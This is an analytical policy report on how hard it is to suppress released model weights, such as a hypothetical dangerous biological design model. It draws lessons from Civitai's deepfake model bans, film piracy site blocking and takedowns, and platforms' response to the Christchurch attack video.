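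But users were saving and re-uploading models before Civitai had finished removing them, as 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported. Civitai had also promised uploaders a short period when they could still access their own files. Allowing this was considerate to hobbyists, but would be a serious mistake with a dangerous biological model.

The pressure was very slow if measured from the first "Celebrity" model, which was published two and a half years before the ban. The ban came about four months after the January ultimatum, and a round of rule changes in between failed to satisfy the processor. But once the new payment partners set a condition and a deadline, Civitai announced the ban within days.

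Even that last speed would be hard to match with a biological model. The image hubs had drawn bad publicity for more than a year before their payment processors acted, while a newly released enzyme model would have no such history. Someone outside the payment company would have to recognise the danger and persuade the company to press the hub, so contacting the hub directly would be quicker.

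## Where did the removed image models go?

Within two months of Civitai's ban on models of real people, users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the deleted models to Hugging Face. 404 Media found the copies in July 2025 using a list of deleted models from Wagner and Cetinic, two University of Zurich researchers. Their paper, *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025), counted 33,804 models of real people on Civitai in January 2025. Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models after the ban, according to 404 Media, so about a tenth of them were back on a mainstream hub. The true share may be higher, since 404 Media could only count the copies it traced.

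### Five thousand copies on Hugging Face

Civitai's users organised the re-uploading themselves. They began saving models through a Discord group in early May, when Civitai indicated that payment processors were forcing it to change its rules. They sped up once Civitai announced the ban. By July the group had hundreds of members, and some shared a program that copied models to Hugging Face in batches.

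The volunteers gave the copies on Hugging Face generic names such as "Test model" and set up a separate website that identified each file and linked to it. A user or moderator who searched Hugging Face for an actress's name would have missed the model of her.

Hugging Face's rules banned sexual content made without consent, but they did not explicitly ban models of a real person's face. That may explain why the innocuous-looking copies stayed up, but not why the site hosted the models described just over a week later in Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. Transformer found dozens of models of female celebrities with openly pornographic file names. It also found one designed to make sexual images of an actress who looked like a teenager in the sample pictures. That model had been on Hugging Face for almost five months, so it was uploaded well before Civitai's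 ban.

Transformer sent Hugging Face the address of every model it had reviewed. By July 24, Hugging Face had removed some but not all of them. It had not banned the few accounts that seemed to have uploaded much of the material.

*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger accusation that Hugging Face let some models stay up for nearly five months "despite multiple requests", and cites 404 Media. But 404 Media's article mentions only requests for comment, and the five months appears to come from Transformer, which reported how long one model had been online. Neither article shows that Hugging Face ignored removal requests for five months. Hugging Face did, however, leave some models up even after a journalist from Transformer had told it exactly where they were.

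Hugging Face could remove models when it wanted to. It took down several that imitated Xi Jinping singing but left up similar models of Joe Biden, who was then US president, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*. A co-founder removed one of the Xi models, partly on the grounds that Hugging Face's terms prohibited impersonation without consent. The company could have applied the same rule to thousands of the Civitai copies.

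### Eight hubs and one archive

Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, looked beyond Hugging Face and searched eight hubs for image models that uploaders advertised for prohibited or restricted uses. They took 99 search terms from the published rules of seven hubs and had OpenAI's GPT-5 read each model's description. This gave them 23,947 entries, dated from October 2022 to May 2026. Two experts checked a sample by hand and found that about 88% of the harmful uses GPT-5 had identified were correct.

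The eighth hub is an archive with no published content rules. Its founders set it up to preserve models that Civitai and other hubs had removed, and it now lists models from many sites.

The count covers more than models for making abusive images of real people. A model qualified if any of the seven hubs restricted its advertised use, even if the hub that hosted it did not. About three-quarters of the entries offered sexual content, and more than a third infringed intellectual property, for example by copying a well-known cartoon character. Only 935, or 4%, offered the likeness of a real person. Wang and colleagues also counted every version and copy separately, so the number of distinct models is lower.

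The paper reports that the hubs themselves had mirrored 40.76% of the entries. The archive accounts for most of this figure, because all 8,318 of its entries point to models from other hubs. Outside the archive, 1,442 of 15,629 entries (about 9%) were labeled as copied by the hub, all of them on three hubs that import models to enlarge their collections. Some uploaders also spread their own work, and about 9% of all entries had descriptions linking to the same model on another hub.

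Other uploaders objected to copying. Four of them added politically sensitive Chinese phrases to their models' descriptions, which made copies easier to trace and might lead a strictly moderated site to remove them. They did this for only 12 models, but it could work because automated moderation usually checks the text around a model rather than the weights.

People could still reach 997 models through the archive after Civitai had removed them, and this is the most important number for suppression. The abstract's 11.99% for models that archiving kept accessible after bans is a share of the 8,318 archive entries, not of all 23,947 entries. The share of all entries is about 4%. Neither percentage measures how well Civitai's bans worked, because that depends on how many models Civitai removed in total.

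The archive mostly links to files that other companies store. About 69% of its entries had a direct link to a file, and nearly all of these had a link to Civitai. A quarter of all entries had a link to Hugging Face. Once Civitai deletes a file, the link to it presumably stops working, and the entry is then useful only if someone has stored another copy.

### A surge on one day

More entries date from April 2025 than from any other month. The archive held 62% of that month's entries, and 79% of those were dated April 24, the day after Civitai tightened its rules. Wang and colleagues describe this as a mass migration of models and suggest that the new rules influenced where developers published.

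A bulk import by the archive's operators or a few volunteers seems more likely than a move by uploaders. If uploaders had moved, new entries on Civitai should have dropped, but they barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May. The monthly figures imply that at least several hundred archive entries are dated April 24, and 404 Media reports that the users' organised effort began in May. One person running a script explains the shared date more easily than hundreds of people making the same decision on the same day. The date may just record when each model entered the archive's database.

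Civitai's new rules could still have prompted the import. But a bulk import would mean that just a few people had preserved many models, including some that no hub had yet decided to ban. Civitai did not ban models of real people until a month later.

The archive's entries average about 23,000 downloads each, compared with about 1,500 on Civitai, but this may not mean the archive is busier. It takes its descriptions from the original hubs and may have taken their download counts too.

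### Links on a 4chan board

For *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected 3,661 threads over 41 days in early 2026 from a 4chan board where users ask for sexual images of real people. They then gathered links to models from the threads and from the how-to guides that users shared there.

Researchers found 4,216 working links to models. Publishers described 1,451 of these models as sexual, and 864 of those were LoRAs of a specific person, almost always a female celebrity.

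Users had shared 98.7% of the sexual models through a single archive, which Cui and colleagues do not name. Nearly all the models shared there came from Hugging Face or Civitai, and 63.0% had been deleted from their original platform at least once. Deletion did not keep these models from this community. Cui and colleagues conclude that hubs should focus on stopping harmful models before they are published.

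The 98.7% figure may be weaker evidence of users' habits than it seems, because a single guide can contain a long list of links, and its author's preference for one archive could account for hundreds of models. Uploaders may also have chosen to delete some of the models themselves. People also linked to the archive for models that had never been removed from their original platform, when they could have linked to a mainstream hub, so they were using it as an ordinary catalogue as well as a place to recover lost files.

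### Models that vanished and people who gave up

Both studies began with models that people could still find, so neither team could count models that Civitai had deleted and nobody had saved.

The 63% figure is therefore easy to misread. It is the share of surviving models that a platform had deleted. Leakage depends on how many of the deleted models survived, so measuring it also requires the total number of deletions. In the 4chan sample, 63% is roughly 900 models. The published figures would fit 1,000 deletions, in which case 90% of the deleted models survived, or 10,000, in which case only 9% did.

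Leakage is a share of people, so even a perfect count of surviving files would not measure it. Volunteers probably saved the most popular models first, so the tenth of Civitai's deleted models that reappeared on Hugging Face could have met much more than a tenth of the demand. But a file named "Test model" is useless to someone who has never heard of the website that identifies it. Neither study covers people who looked for a deleted model and gave up.

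For a better measurement, researchers could draw a random sample from Wagner and Cetinic's list of deleted models, weight each model by its downloads before the ban, and check every month whether a public copy still worked. This would give a rough upper limit on leakage through public sites, since nobody can download a copy that is no longer there. Finding out how many people gave up looking would probably take a survey.

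Many people on the 4chan board never needed a model because they posted a photograph and asked someone with the right models and hardware to make the image. The most prolific of these producers made 780 of the 24,105 images and videos that Cui and colleagues identified. Someone who couldn't find a deleted model could therefore still get an image from someone who had kept the model.

The ban on models of real people also did not cover the base models they were built on. About 56% of the images and videos on the board showed people who were not celebrities, and a user can now make such a picture from one photograph, without a LoRA of that person. Anyone could still download the Stable Diffusion models, which produced 42% of the fully synthetic images, and a Chinese model family called Wan, which produced two-thirds of the videos.

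How a developer builds a base model can affect how people use it later. Kamachee and colleagues counted the models on Civitai that were tagged for sexual content and based on one of three generations of Stable Diffusion. They found 37,075 based on the first generation and 19,015 on a later one, SDXL, but only 186 on the second, whose developer had filtered sexual images out of the training data. They acknowledge that other differences between the models may have contributed. Users who disliked the filtered model could also keep using the old one, so the comparison does not show that abuse fell overall.

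### Weak enforcement or lack of reach?

A copy can remain available because a company that could delete it doesn't (weak enforcement), or because it is somewhere no cooperative company controls (lack of reach). Pressure can make a company enforce its rules better, but Hugging Face cannot remove a file from someone else's server.

Much of the failure with the image models came from weak enforcement. Wang and colleagues followed the archive's file links to Hugging Face and found 3,820 files in 942 repositories (roughly, folders), uploaded by only 424 accounts. About 80% of the repositories had no description, and only 12% had Hugging Face's warning label for adult material. The company relies heavily on reports from users, who are unlikely to report a file they cannot identify.

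But the archive was public, so Hugging Face's staff could have followed the same links as the researchers. They would have needed to examine fewer than a thousand repositories to deal with every copy that Wang and colleagues traced, which would be manageable for a company worth billions of dollars.

Two of the repositories contained the same 9,982 files, and Wang and colleagues had identified only 365 of these as models advertised for restricted uses. Deleting one repository would have achieved almost nothing, because the other held the same files. Deleting both would have been quick but might have removed thousands of harmless models. Deleting only the identified models from each would have taken longer.

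Some models also became available as paid online services. Wang and colleagues found that two companies that run image models for software developers offered 3,930 of the models in the study, including 1,517 that matched entries from the archive. Customers can use these models without having the weights. Both companies operate openly, so this is also mostly a question of enforcement.

The image case barely tested whether models would spread through hosts that pressure can't reach, because fewer than 5% of the archive's entries had a file link to any host other than Civitai, Hugging Face or Tensor.Art. If Hugging Face had removed its copies and banned the accounts, the volunteers might have moved to a less cooperative host, or many might have lost interest. Nobody knows, because Hugging Face did not try removals and bans on that scale.

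### One dangerous file instead of 50,000

If the enzyme model turned out to be dangerous and every major provider wanted it gone, removing it would in some ways be much easier than removing the image models. A hub would have to find copies of one model instead of 50,000. If the providers shared the file's hash, as Wang and colleagues recommend for image models, the hub could also check unlabelled uploads for exact copies.

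The hubs would also have a clearer reason to act against a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Transformer noted that neither the United States nor Britain had explicitly banned distributing tools for making sexual deepfakes, although sharing the images was already illegal in both countries. Hugging Face could handle the Civitai copies through its ordinary complaints process. It would be surprising if the company handled a credible warning about a biological weapon the same way.

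The lesson that applies most directly to dangerous biological models is that advance notice gives users time to save copies. Civitai's users had several weeks to do so between the first signs of new rules and the ban, so a hub with such a model should remove it first and explain afterwards.

The enzyme model would probably have fewer determined defenders than the image models did. Most scientists would delete a file if they believed the warning, but some might keep it to finish a project or because they thought the danger was exaggerated. The April import suggests that even one person who routinely copies whole collections could save the enzyme model without knowing what it does.

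Kamachee and colleagues argue that making abusive image models harder to get reduces harm even when copies remain, partly because many people who make such images are teenagers with little technical skill. That reason applies less to a biological model, since few teenagers could turn its output into a weapon.

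## What does piracy enforcement show about site blocking and takedowns?

Studies of the removed image models could not measure how many people looked for a file and gave up. Researchers who study film piracy can come closer to measuring this, because market-research companies pay thousands of people to run software that records which websites they visit. Researchers can then compare the same people's browsing before and after a court or the police act against a site.

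### Blocking one site, then dozens

In April 2012 British courts ordered six internet providers, which together served 98% of the market, to block The Pirate Bay. It was the country's most popular piracy site and catalogued links for peer-to-peer sharing. The same providers had to block 19 more sites that offered films and television in November 2013, and another 53 in November 2014. The providers stopped connecting their customers to these sites, but the films stayed online.

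*The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) compared the three rounds of blocking. The blocks covered nearly all of Britain, which left no unaffected group for comparison, so the researchers compared heavy users of the blocked sites with people who had used them little or never. If the heavy users changed their habits more than the others just after a block, the block is the most likely reason. For 2014, the researchers had monthly records for 24,620 people. For the earlier rounds, the tracking company gave them only averages for ten groups of at least 200 people each, citing privacy.

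Blocking The Pirate Bay alone produced no lasting rise in visits to paid streaming services such as Netflix. After the 2013 round of blocking, people who had used the blocked sites visited paid services 8% more than they otherwise would have, and after the 2014 round, 7% to 12% more. Because these people averaged only about 2.4 such visits a month, the increase amounts to roughly one extra visit every four to six months. They also became 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points more likely to start paying for a service.

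The heaviest users changed their behavior most. For 2012 and 2013, the table shows the group that had used the blocked sites most, and for 2014 it shows 122 people who had visited them at least 50 times a month. A VPN makes a connection appear to come from somewhere else, which gets round a national block.

| Average visits a month, before → after | 2012: one site blocked | 2013: 19 sites blocked | 2014: 53 sites blocked |
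|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked sites | 231.2 → 11.7 | 51.5 → 5.0 | 84.7 → 15.6 |
| Other piracy sites | 95.6 → 114.6 | 14.9 → 9.4 | 179.2 → 62.1 |
| VPN sites | 0.6 → 1.7 | 0.1 → 0.7 | 0.1 → 0.2 |
| Paid streaming sites | 2.7 → 2.0 | 3.9 → 6.8 | 1.0 → 3.2 |

Blocking The Pirate Bay seems to have reduced piracy among its heaviest users. They made about 220 fewer visits a month to that site and only 19 more to other piracy sites. Their total visits to piracy sites fell by 61%, compared with 78% and 71% in the later rounds of blocking. Danaher and colleagues liken blocking a single site to cutting off one head of the Hydra and write that it leaves "no curb on pirating activity", which seems too pessimistic given their own visit counts.

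Blocking probably doesn't account for all of that fall. The tracking software may have missed new copies of The Pirate Bay at other addresses, and people classed as heavy users after three months of heavy use tend to visit less afterwards, even without blocking. The evidence that blocking many sites works better than blocking one is much stronger for increasing legal viewing than for reducing piracy. The researchers make no claim about how far the 2014 blocks reduced visits to unblocked piracy sites, because heavy users had already begun to visit those sites less.

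The study comes from a research programme at Carnegie Mellon University that receives gifts from the Motion Picture Association of America, the Hollywood studios' trade group. The researchers report that nobody outside controlled the work. The studios presumably welcome the conclusion that courts should block many sites at once, but not the finding that the best-known block did not increase legal viewing.

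### Shutting a site down

A shutdown closes the site itself, for everyone. It may also remove the files, depending on what the site stored.

Users of the file host Megaupload had uploaded about 25 million gigabytes, much of it pirated film, and the site accounted for about 4% of the world's internet traffic. The US Department of Justice seized its servers on January 19, 2012, and within three days nobody could download anything from it.

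About 17% of internet users in Spain visited Megaupload or its sister site in December 2011, compared with less than 2% in the United States. Danaher and Smith (2014), in *Gone in 60 Seconds*, reasoned that if the shutdown pushed people towards legal films, sales should rise most where Megaupload had been most popular. They found this pattern across 12 countries over 18 weeks. They estimate that the shutdown raised three studios' revenue from digital sales and rentals by 6.5% to 8.5%. The pattern did not recur the following winter, so it was probably not seasonal.

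Consumers made between 53,500 and 66,400 extra purchases and rentals a week. Up to 24 million people in those countries had visited the two sites in December, so this is about one extra transaction a week for every 400 former visitors. The rest may have bought DVDs, watched another studio's films, moved to another pirate site or given up, and the sales figures don't show how many did each. Danaher and Smith also point out that other file hosts changed their policies in response to the Megaupload case, so the estimate includes the effect of those changes. Their paper belongs to the same Carnegie Mellon programme, and the studios supplied the sales data but had no say over the findings.

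Seven months earlier, on June 8, 2011, German police had closed kino.to and arrested its operators. The site was mainly a directory. It offered at least 1.3 million links to films and television episodes, but its owners' servers held the files behind fewer than 1% of them. The raid removed a convenient list, and nearly all the files remained on other companies' servers.

Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert (2018), in *Catch Me if You Can*, followed 5,000 internet users in each of Germany, France, Italy and Britain throughout 2011. Almost nobody outside Germany had used the pirate streaming site kino.to, so the other three countries served as the comparison group. Before the raid on kino.to, the site received 79% of the German sample's visits to pirate streaming sites. After the raid, its former users cut their visits to all such sites by about 27%. If kino.to had also received 79% of these users'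 own visits, about two-thirds of the visits it lost moved to other pirate streaming sites. This estimate is rough, partly because the statistical model handles weeks with no visits awkwardly.

The drop was deepest in the first five weeks, but by the end of the year total visits in Germany were almost back to their earlier level. Over the whole period after the raid, piracy among all Germans in the sample was 4.5% lower on average. A new site, kinoX.to, took about a third of the visits, the former runner-up took another third, and 17 smaller sites shared the rest. The police would now have needed several raids to match the effect of the first. Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert (2015) concluded in an earlier version of the study, *Online Copyright Enforcement, Consumer Behavior, and Market Structure*, that this split made the market more resistant to future action.

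The raid also drew new users to piracy. Germans who had never visited kino.to but read a news article about its closure increased their visits to pirate streaming sites by about 35%. The effect came mainly from articles that named other sites or told readers that streaming was probably legal. Only 100 people in the sample were in this group, so the exact figure is unreliable, but the explanation is plausible.

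Aguiar and his co-authors found no overall rise in visits to cinema websites, paid online services or Amazon's DVD pages. Portugal's public science foundation supported the research, and one of the three worked for the European Commission. Megaupload and kino.to were different kinds of site, which could explain why these results differ from those of the studio-funded research, without any bias from funders.

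Seizing a site's domain name is a milder measure that leaves the servers running. US authorities were able to seize the .com and .org addresses of the Spanish site Rojadirecta because both domain endings were under US jurisdiction. Many file-sharing sites avoid this risk by using another country's domain ending.

### Removing one link at a time

US copyright law protects file hosts from liability for their users' piracy if, among other things, they disable a file when the copyright owner sends a takedown notice. Most hosts, including many abroad, claimed to honour these notices. Copyright owners sent huge numbers of them. In September 2009, Warner Bros. was getting 2,500 links a day removed from Megaupload alone.

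Lauinger, Szydlowski and colleagues (2013), in *Clickonomics*, examined whether takedowns made pirated material hard to find. They gathered about six million links from two websites that list newly released films, music, books and software. Over a total of 12 months in 2011 and 2012, they repeatedly checked whether 1.4 million of the files were still online. They concluded that the takedowns were noticeable but had little effect on the overall supply. Other websites listed more copies, so pirated material was even easier to get than it was through these two sites alone.

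Takedown notices achieved so little because uploaders and the sites they used had prepared for them. Uploaders routinely uploaded the same file to several hosts, and many listing sites checked for dead links and replaced them. At least one service automatically re-uploaded deleted files.

Spare copies can keep a film available even after most links to it are removed. The German court that heard the kino.to case found that the site offered about ten links for each film. Suppose that copyright owners remove 90% of all links, and that each link's survival is independent of the others. The chance that all ten links to a film are gone is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, so viewers could still find a working copy of about two films in three. To make nine films in ten unavailable, the owners would have to remove about 99% of the links. In practice, links on the same page tend to disappear together,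 which helps the owners somewhat.

Lauinger and colleagues measured supply and had no data on whether anybody stopped downloading. Reimers studied e-book sales, in work summarised by Danaher and colleagues. Publishers had hired a company to get pirated copies of certain titles taken down and removed from search results, and those titles sold about 15% more. The two findings are compatible because a pirated book can remain available to people who search hard even if ordinary readers give up after one or two tries and buy it.

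### Does the number of sites explain the results?

Danaher and colleagues think that blocking many piracy sites at once moves more people to legal services than blocking one, because switching sites takes effort. Someone who loses one favourite site probably knows another, but someone who loses twenty has to find a new one, learn how it works and risk malicious software. Paying a few pounds a month for Netflix may then seem reasonable.

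A large round of blocks might also frighten people by signalling that the authorities are serious. The researchers consider this less likely because in 2013 visits to unblocked file hosts fell but visits to unblocked peer-to-peer sites did not, and fear should have reduced both. Several of the blocked sites were directories that pointed to file hosts, so losing them would make the hosts' files harder to find without affecting peer-to-peer sharing. This is a sensible reading, but it relies on averages for only ten groups. Heavy users had also started moving to other peer-to-peer sites before the blocks began, which makes the comparison less reliable.

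The same paper cites an experiment with search engines that provides better evidence about effort. When the experimenters moved pirate links for films lower in the results, without removing or blocking any files, people watched more films legally.

The number of working routes that remain seems to matter more than the number of sites in a court order. Megaupload was a single business, yet closing it had about the same effect on legal viewing as the later British blocks of many sites. It held the files, so links to them from every directory stopped working at once. Kino.to had most of the German audience but controlled very little of the supply, so its rivals could offer much the same films the day after it closed. A Dutch block of The Pirate Bay, which also left the files online, produced no lasting fall in piracy either.

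Timing could explain part of the British pattern. Netflix launched in Britain in January 2012, only four months before the Pirate Bay block, and paid streaming was much more common by late 2013. Blocking one site might also have increased legal viewing if it had happened two years later. We can't tell from three rounds of blocking in three different years. The rise in legal sales after Megaupload closed, also in early 2012, is some evidence against this explanation, but those customers were buying or renting single films, which online shops in several countries already offered.

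It is also unclear how much blocking more sites adds. Blocking 53 sites in 2014 raised legal viewing by about as much as blocking 19 had the year before. *Website Blocking Revisited* suggests that returns may diminish because the remaining pirates are more scattered or less willing to pay. The 2013 result is also less certain than the 2014 one, and narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance under a stricter test. The data for each British round cover only the three months after the block. Legal viewing stayed higher throughout, but people may have found new sites later.

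The pattern is probably real, at least for people who would accept a legal film. The evidence that blocking many sites works is much weaker for people who only want the pirated copy.

### From film viewers to someone who wants a dangerous model

Piracy researchers count visits or sales, which can fall sharply even when leakage does not. The heaviest users in the 2014 study made 71% fewer visits to piracy sites after the blocks, but they still made about 78 a month. Probably few of them went without the film they most wanted to see. The study reports a clear success, but leakage among these users may have been close to 100%.

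Blocking that reduces film piracy is less effective against someone who needs a file only once. Suppose, for illustration, that a block makes four in five attempts fail. A viewer who tries once for each of ten films gets two of them on average. Someone who wants one particular file has a 67% chance of getting it within five independent attempts, and an 89% chance within ten. Real attempts aren't independent, since a file that no longer exists anywhere will be missing every time. But a person who has downloaded the weights of a biological design model can keep using them for years, so the block inconveniences them only until their first success, while it inconveniences a film viewer with each new film.

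Viewers could also switch to Netflix, which offered the same kind of entertainment without the malware. Danaher and colleagues put its price in Britain at £6.99 to £9.99 a month. Most scientists who lost access to the enzyme model would also have reasonable alternatives. They could use a similar model that nobody considers dangerous, or apply to the developer for managed access, in which the developer checks their identity and intended use.

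An attacker may have no such substitute. A safer model is useless to someone who wants the dangerous capability, and someone planning a crime will not want an identity check. A good legal alternative would therefore mostly draw away people who were never a danger, and downloads could fall sharply while the risk barely changed. The alternative would still be worth having, because it would spare honest users trouble and reduce demand for unofficial copies.

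The 2011 shutdown of Kino.to is probably a better guide than the later British blocks to how someone seeking dangerous model weights would respond. Germans had few convenient legal services at the time, so a former user's easiest option was another pirate site. Even so, only part of the lost viewing moved elsewhere, perhaps because many users only wanted an evening's entertainment and could do something else instead. Someone who has planned an attack around a particular model is less likely to give up after a failed download.

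Danaher and colleagues found hints that the most committed users adapted best. After the 2012 block, only the two groups of heaviest users, out of ten, visited other peer-to-peer sites more than before, and the heaviest group's visits to VPN services nearly tripled. A film studio can ignore a few determined people because it earns money from each viewer it wins back, whatever the others do. With a dangerous model, most of the remaining risk may come from those few, as in the earlier calculation with one skilled person among 20.

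In some ways, though, film piracy may be a harder problem than dangerous weights. Pirated films were profitable. Megaupload took in at least $150 million in subscriptions over about six years, and kino.to earned an estimated €150,000 a month from advertising. With that much money available, somebody will replace a lost site or a dead link. Hardly anyone would pay to advertise beside a protein model. A single scientific file might also have only a handful of public copies, compared with ten for each of 21,000 films, so finding them all might be feasible. Volunteers did preserve image models without being paid, but they enjoyed using those models.

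Site blocking is less suited to model weights than takedowns are. Most copies of the enzyme model would be on a hub or a university server, and no sensible court would block a whole country's access to either to stop one file, because that would also block lawful work. A block makes more sense against a site that exists mainly to list or host models that hubs have removed. The British evidence suggests blocking all such sites together and getting search engines to drop them at the same time. Blocking would still be slow. Five of the six internet providers carried out the April 2012 order in May, and the sixth did so in June.

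The kino.to raid also suggests that enforcement can publicize its targets. A government that asks a court to block a list of sites usually has to name them, and reporters will repeat the names. This may bring some new viewers to pirated films, but with a little-known model, an attacker could learn from the announcement that it exists, that experts consider it dangerous, and where to start looking.

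## How fast can platforms suppress a file that people are determined to spread?

British access providers took weeks to carry out the court order against The Pirate Bay. After a gunman livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, on March 15, 2019, access providers there started blocking websites that same afternoon, without any order. Facebook and YouTube were also trying to remove the video. Companies are unlikely to cooperate more readily against any other file, so the case is a good indication of how fast suppression can be.

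### From a livestream to 1.5 million copies

The gunman, who killed 51 people, had planned the publicity as well as the attack. New Zealand's Royal Commission of Inquiry later established when he took each step. Facebook gave its own account in two statements by executives, *Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019) and *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (Rosen, 2019). The table combines these three sources.

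| New Zealand time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1.26 pm | The gunman posts links to his manifesto, which he has put on seven file-sharing sites |
| 1.28 pm | He announces the attack on 8chan, a message board popular with white supremacists, and links to his Facebook page |
| 1.33 pm | The livestream begins |
| 1.40 pm | He starts shooting |
| 1.51 pm | The livestream ends, with fewer than 200 views and no reports from users |
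| About 2.02 pm | A user reports the video to Facebook for the first time |
| Not published | Police contact Facebook, which removes the video "within minutes", after about 4,000 views |
| First 24 hours | Facebook blocks or removes about 1.5 million copies |

Facebook's accounts of when police asked it to remove the video are hard to reconcile. On the day of the attack, the company said that police had alerted it "shortly after the livestream commenced" (Meyer, 2019, *Facebook Scrambles to Remove New Zealand Mosque Attacker's Livestreamed Video*). But someone reported the original video 29 minutes after it began, and 22 minutes after the shooting started, so it was presumably still online then. Either the police contacted Facebook later than it first suggested, or the removal took longer than "within minutes" implies.

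Before anyone alerted Facebook to the video, an 8chan user had already posted a link to a copy on a file-sharing site. Rosen believes the wider circulation started with that copy, because many later ones showed the same browser toolbar. Very few people had seen the original, but within a day Facebook had dealt with about 375 copies for every view of it.

### How many copies passed the upload filter?

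Facebook blocked more than 1.2 million of the 1.5 million copies during upload and removed the other 300,000 or so after they had appeared on the site. The filter therefore caught about 80% of the copies that Facebook knew about, but an average of at least three or four copies still got through every second.

The real number must be higher, because Facebook could only count the copies it found. If it missed another 300,000 that day, the filter caught two-thirds of them all. The Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* found eight clips still on Facebook a year later, although the company had by then removed 4.5 million pieces of content related to the attack.

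These counts do not show how many people saw the video or how many tried to upload it. Facebook did not publish how long the 300,000 copies stayed up or how many views they had, and one person can attempt many uploads.

Nobody can work out how many copies of the mosque shooting video spread across the whole internet. In KETR's *YouTube's Chief Product Officer On How The Company Responded To Mosque Shootings* (2019), Neal Mohan said that YouTube at times received about one copy a second and that it removed tens of thousands. He would not claim that YouTube had found them all. People also sent copies privately and posted them on smaller sites, and television channels broadcast parts of the footage.

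### Why matching failed on edited copies

Facebook computed a perceptual hash of the original video so that its systems could recognise close copies automatically. A perceptual hash is a short string that stays similar when the picture changes only a little. A company can set such a system to accept looser matches, which catches more edited copies but also more innocent videos.

Many copies of the Christchurch video had changed too much for the system to recognise. Rosen describes a core group who kept editing the video to get it past the filter, and a much larger group who got past it by accident. Filming a television with a phone, for example, changes the angle, colours and edges of the picture, but viewers can still see what is happening. Facebook eventually found more than 800 visually distinct versions. It also began to match the soundtrack, which often stayed the same when the picture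 changed.

Matching can't start until someone has identified the first copy. Facebook's other automatic systems, which look for violence in general, missed the livestream because they had learned from very few examples like it. Rosen says a more sensitive system might have flagged thousands of harmless video-game streams, making the real attack harder to find.

YouTube had the same difficulty, and a few hours into the crisis it stopped waiting for human reviewers and removed everything its software flagged. It knew this would also remove legitimate news reports, whose publishers could appeal. It also temporarily disabled several search functions, according to The Independent. YouTube decided that wrongly removing some videos for a few days was better than leaving copies of the footage up, which seems reasonable for an emergency.

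### What the access providers did

Spark, Vodafone NZ and 2degrees, which serve most New Zealanders, jointly blocked sites that hosted the footage. According to the Department of Internal Affairs' *The Department’s response to the Christchurch terrorism attack video*, the companies acted under their own terms and conditions, and officials advised them on the video's legal status. The country's chief censor did not announce a formal ban until March 20, according to the Classification Office.

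In an open letter to Facebook, Twitter and Google, *A call from the companies providing internet access* (One NZ, formerly Vodafone NZ), the three companies accepted that they could not keep everyone from the video and apologised for blocking some legitimate content. They hoped mainly to protect customers from seeing the video by accident and to deny the gunman publicity.

In Australia, Telstra blocked 4chan, 8chan and three other sites on March 19, according to SBS's *Telcos block access to websites continuing to host Christchurch terror footage*. Optus, TPG and Vodafone also blocked sites voluntarily, and two more providers followed within weeks (Australian Government, 2019). All of them then asked the government what to do next, because they had blocked whole websites without a clear legal basis.

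The government took almost six months to issue a direction. On September 9 its online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, directed the largest providers to keep blocking eight sites for another six months (Fletcher 2019, *Preventing terrorists from harming Australians online*). The regulator had first asked the sites to remove the material, and most had done so. The other eight were presumably the least cooperative, and people outside Australia could still use them.

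The voluntary blocks were quick because the companies could tell what the video was after watching a few seconds of it. A provider could not check a warning about a protein model that way, and would probably want a legal order before it blocked anything.

### The Christchurch Call and the attack in Buffalo

Two months after the attack, New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, launched the Christchurch Call, a set of voluntary commitments by governments and technology companies to keep terrorist and violent extremist content off the internet. Seventeen countries signed at the start. Facebook announced that it would suspend people from livestreaming after one serious violation of its rules (Harris, 2019, *Facebook Live rules tightened following Christchurch attack*).

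The companies also prepared for the next attack through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body that Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube had founded in 2017. After Christchurch, Facebook had shared hashes of 800 versions of the video with the other members through GIFCT's database. GIFCT turned this kind of improvised cooperation into a Content Incident Protocol. When an attacker's own footage starts to spread, GIFCT can declare an incident, alert every member at once and ask them to add hashes of each version they find.

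The protocol was tested on May 14, 2022, when a gunman killed ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, and streamed the attack on Twitch, Amazon's livestreaming site. Twitch said it stopped the stream less than two minutes after the shooting began. The Christchurch video had probably stayed up at least ten times as long after the shooting there began. GIFCT declared an incident that day, and its members began sharing hashes.

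Only a couple of dozen people had been watching the Buffalo stream, and Twitch had acted about as quickly as anyone could expect. The video survived because one viewer recorded it and Streamable, a smaller video host, was slower to react. A copy on Streamable received more than three million views before the company removed it, and people spread links to that copy on Facebook.

A faster response by Streamable would have prevented many of those views, so the protocol could have achieved more with better coverage, but it could not have recovered the viewer's recording. The Christchurch footage has lasted for the same reason. In 2020 the Royal Commission of Inquiry reported that the video was still available on websites outside New Zealand. In 2023 Newstalk ZB reported that a government team had received more than 700 reports of concern about online content. Based on the percentages it gave,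 about 150 of those reports led to illegal material connected with the Christchurch attack.

### A video needs an audience, but a model needs only one user

Removing most copies of the Christchurch video did a lot of good even though some stayed online. Survivors of the attack saw it while in hospital, and other people came across it when it played automatically in their feeds. Every blocked upload made such encounters less likely and gave the gunman less of the large audience he wanted.

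Coming across the weights of a biological design model harms nobody, and a takedown does not stop a dangerous person who already has them. To illustrate how much delay matters, suppose, with invented numbers, that people download the enzyme model 50 times a day, that each download is by a different person, and that one downloader in 10,000 is dangerous. If the hub removes the model after one day, the chance that at least one dangerous person already has it is 1 − 0.9999^50, or 0.5%. The chance rises to 59% after 180 days, when there have been 9,000 downloads, and to about 84% after a full year.

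In this example, a takedown after six months therefore still prevents some of the risk, provided that it stops later downloads, but most of the risk has already arisen by then. The example may overstate the benefit of late removal, because a new model often gets most of its downloads in the first weeks.

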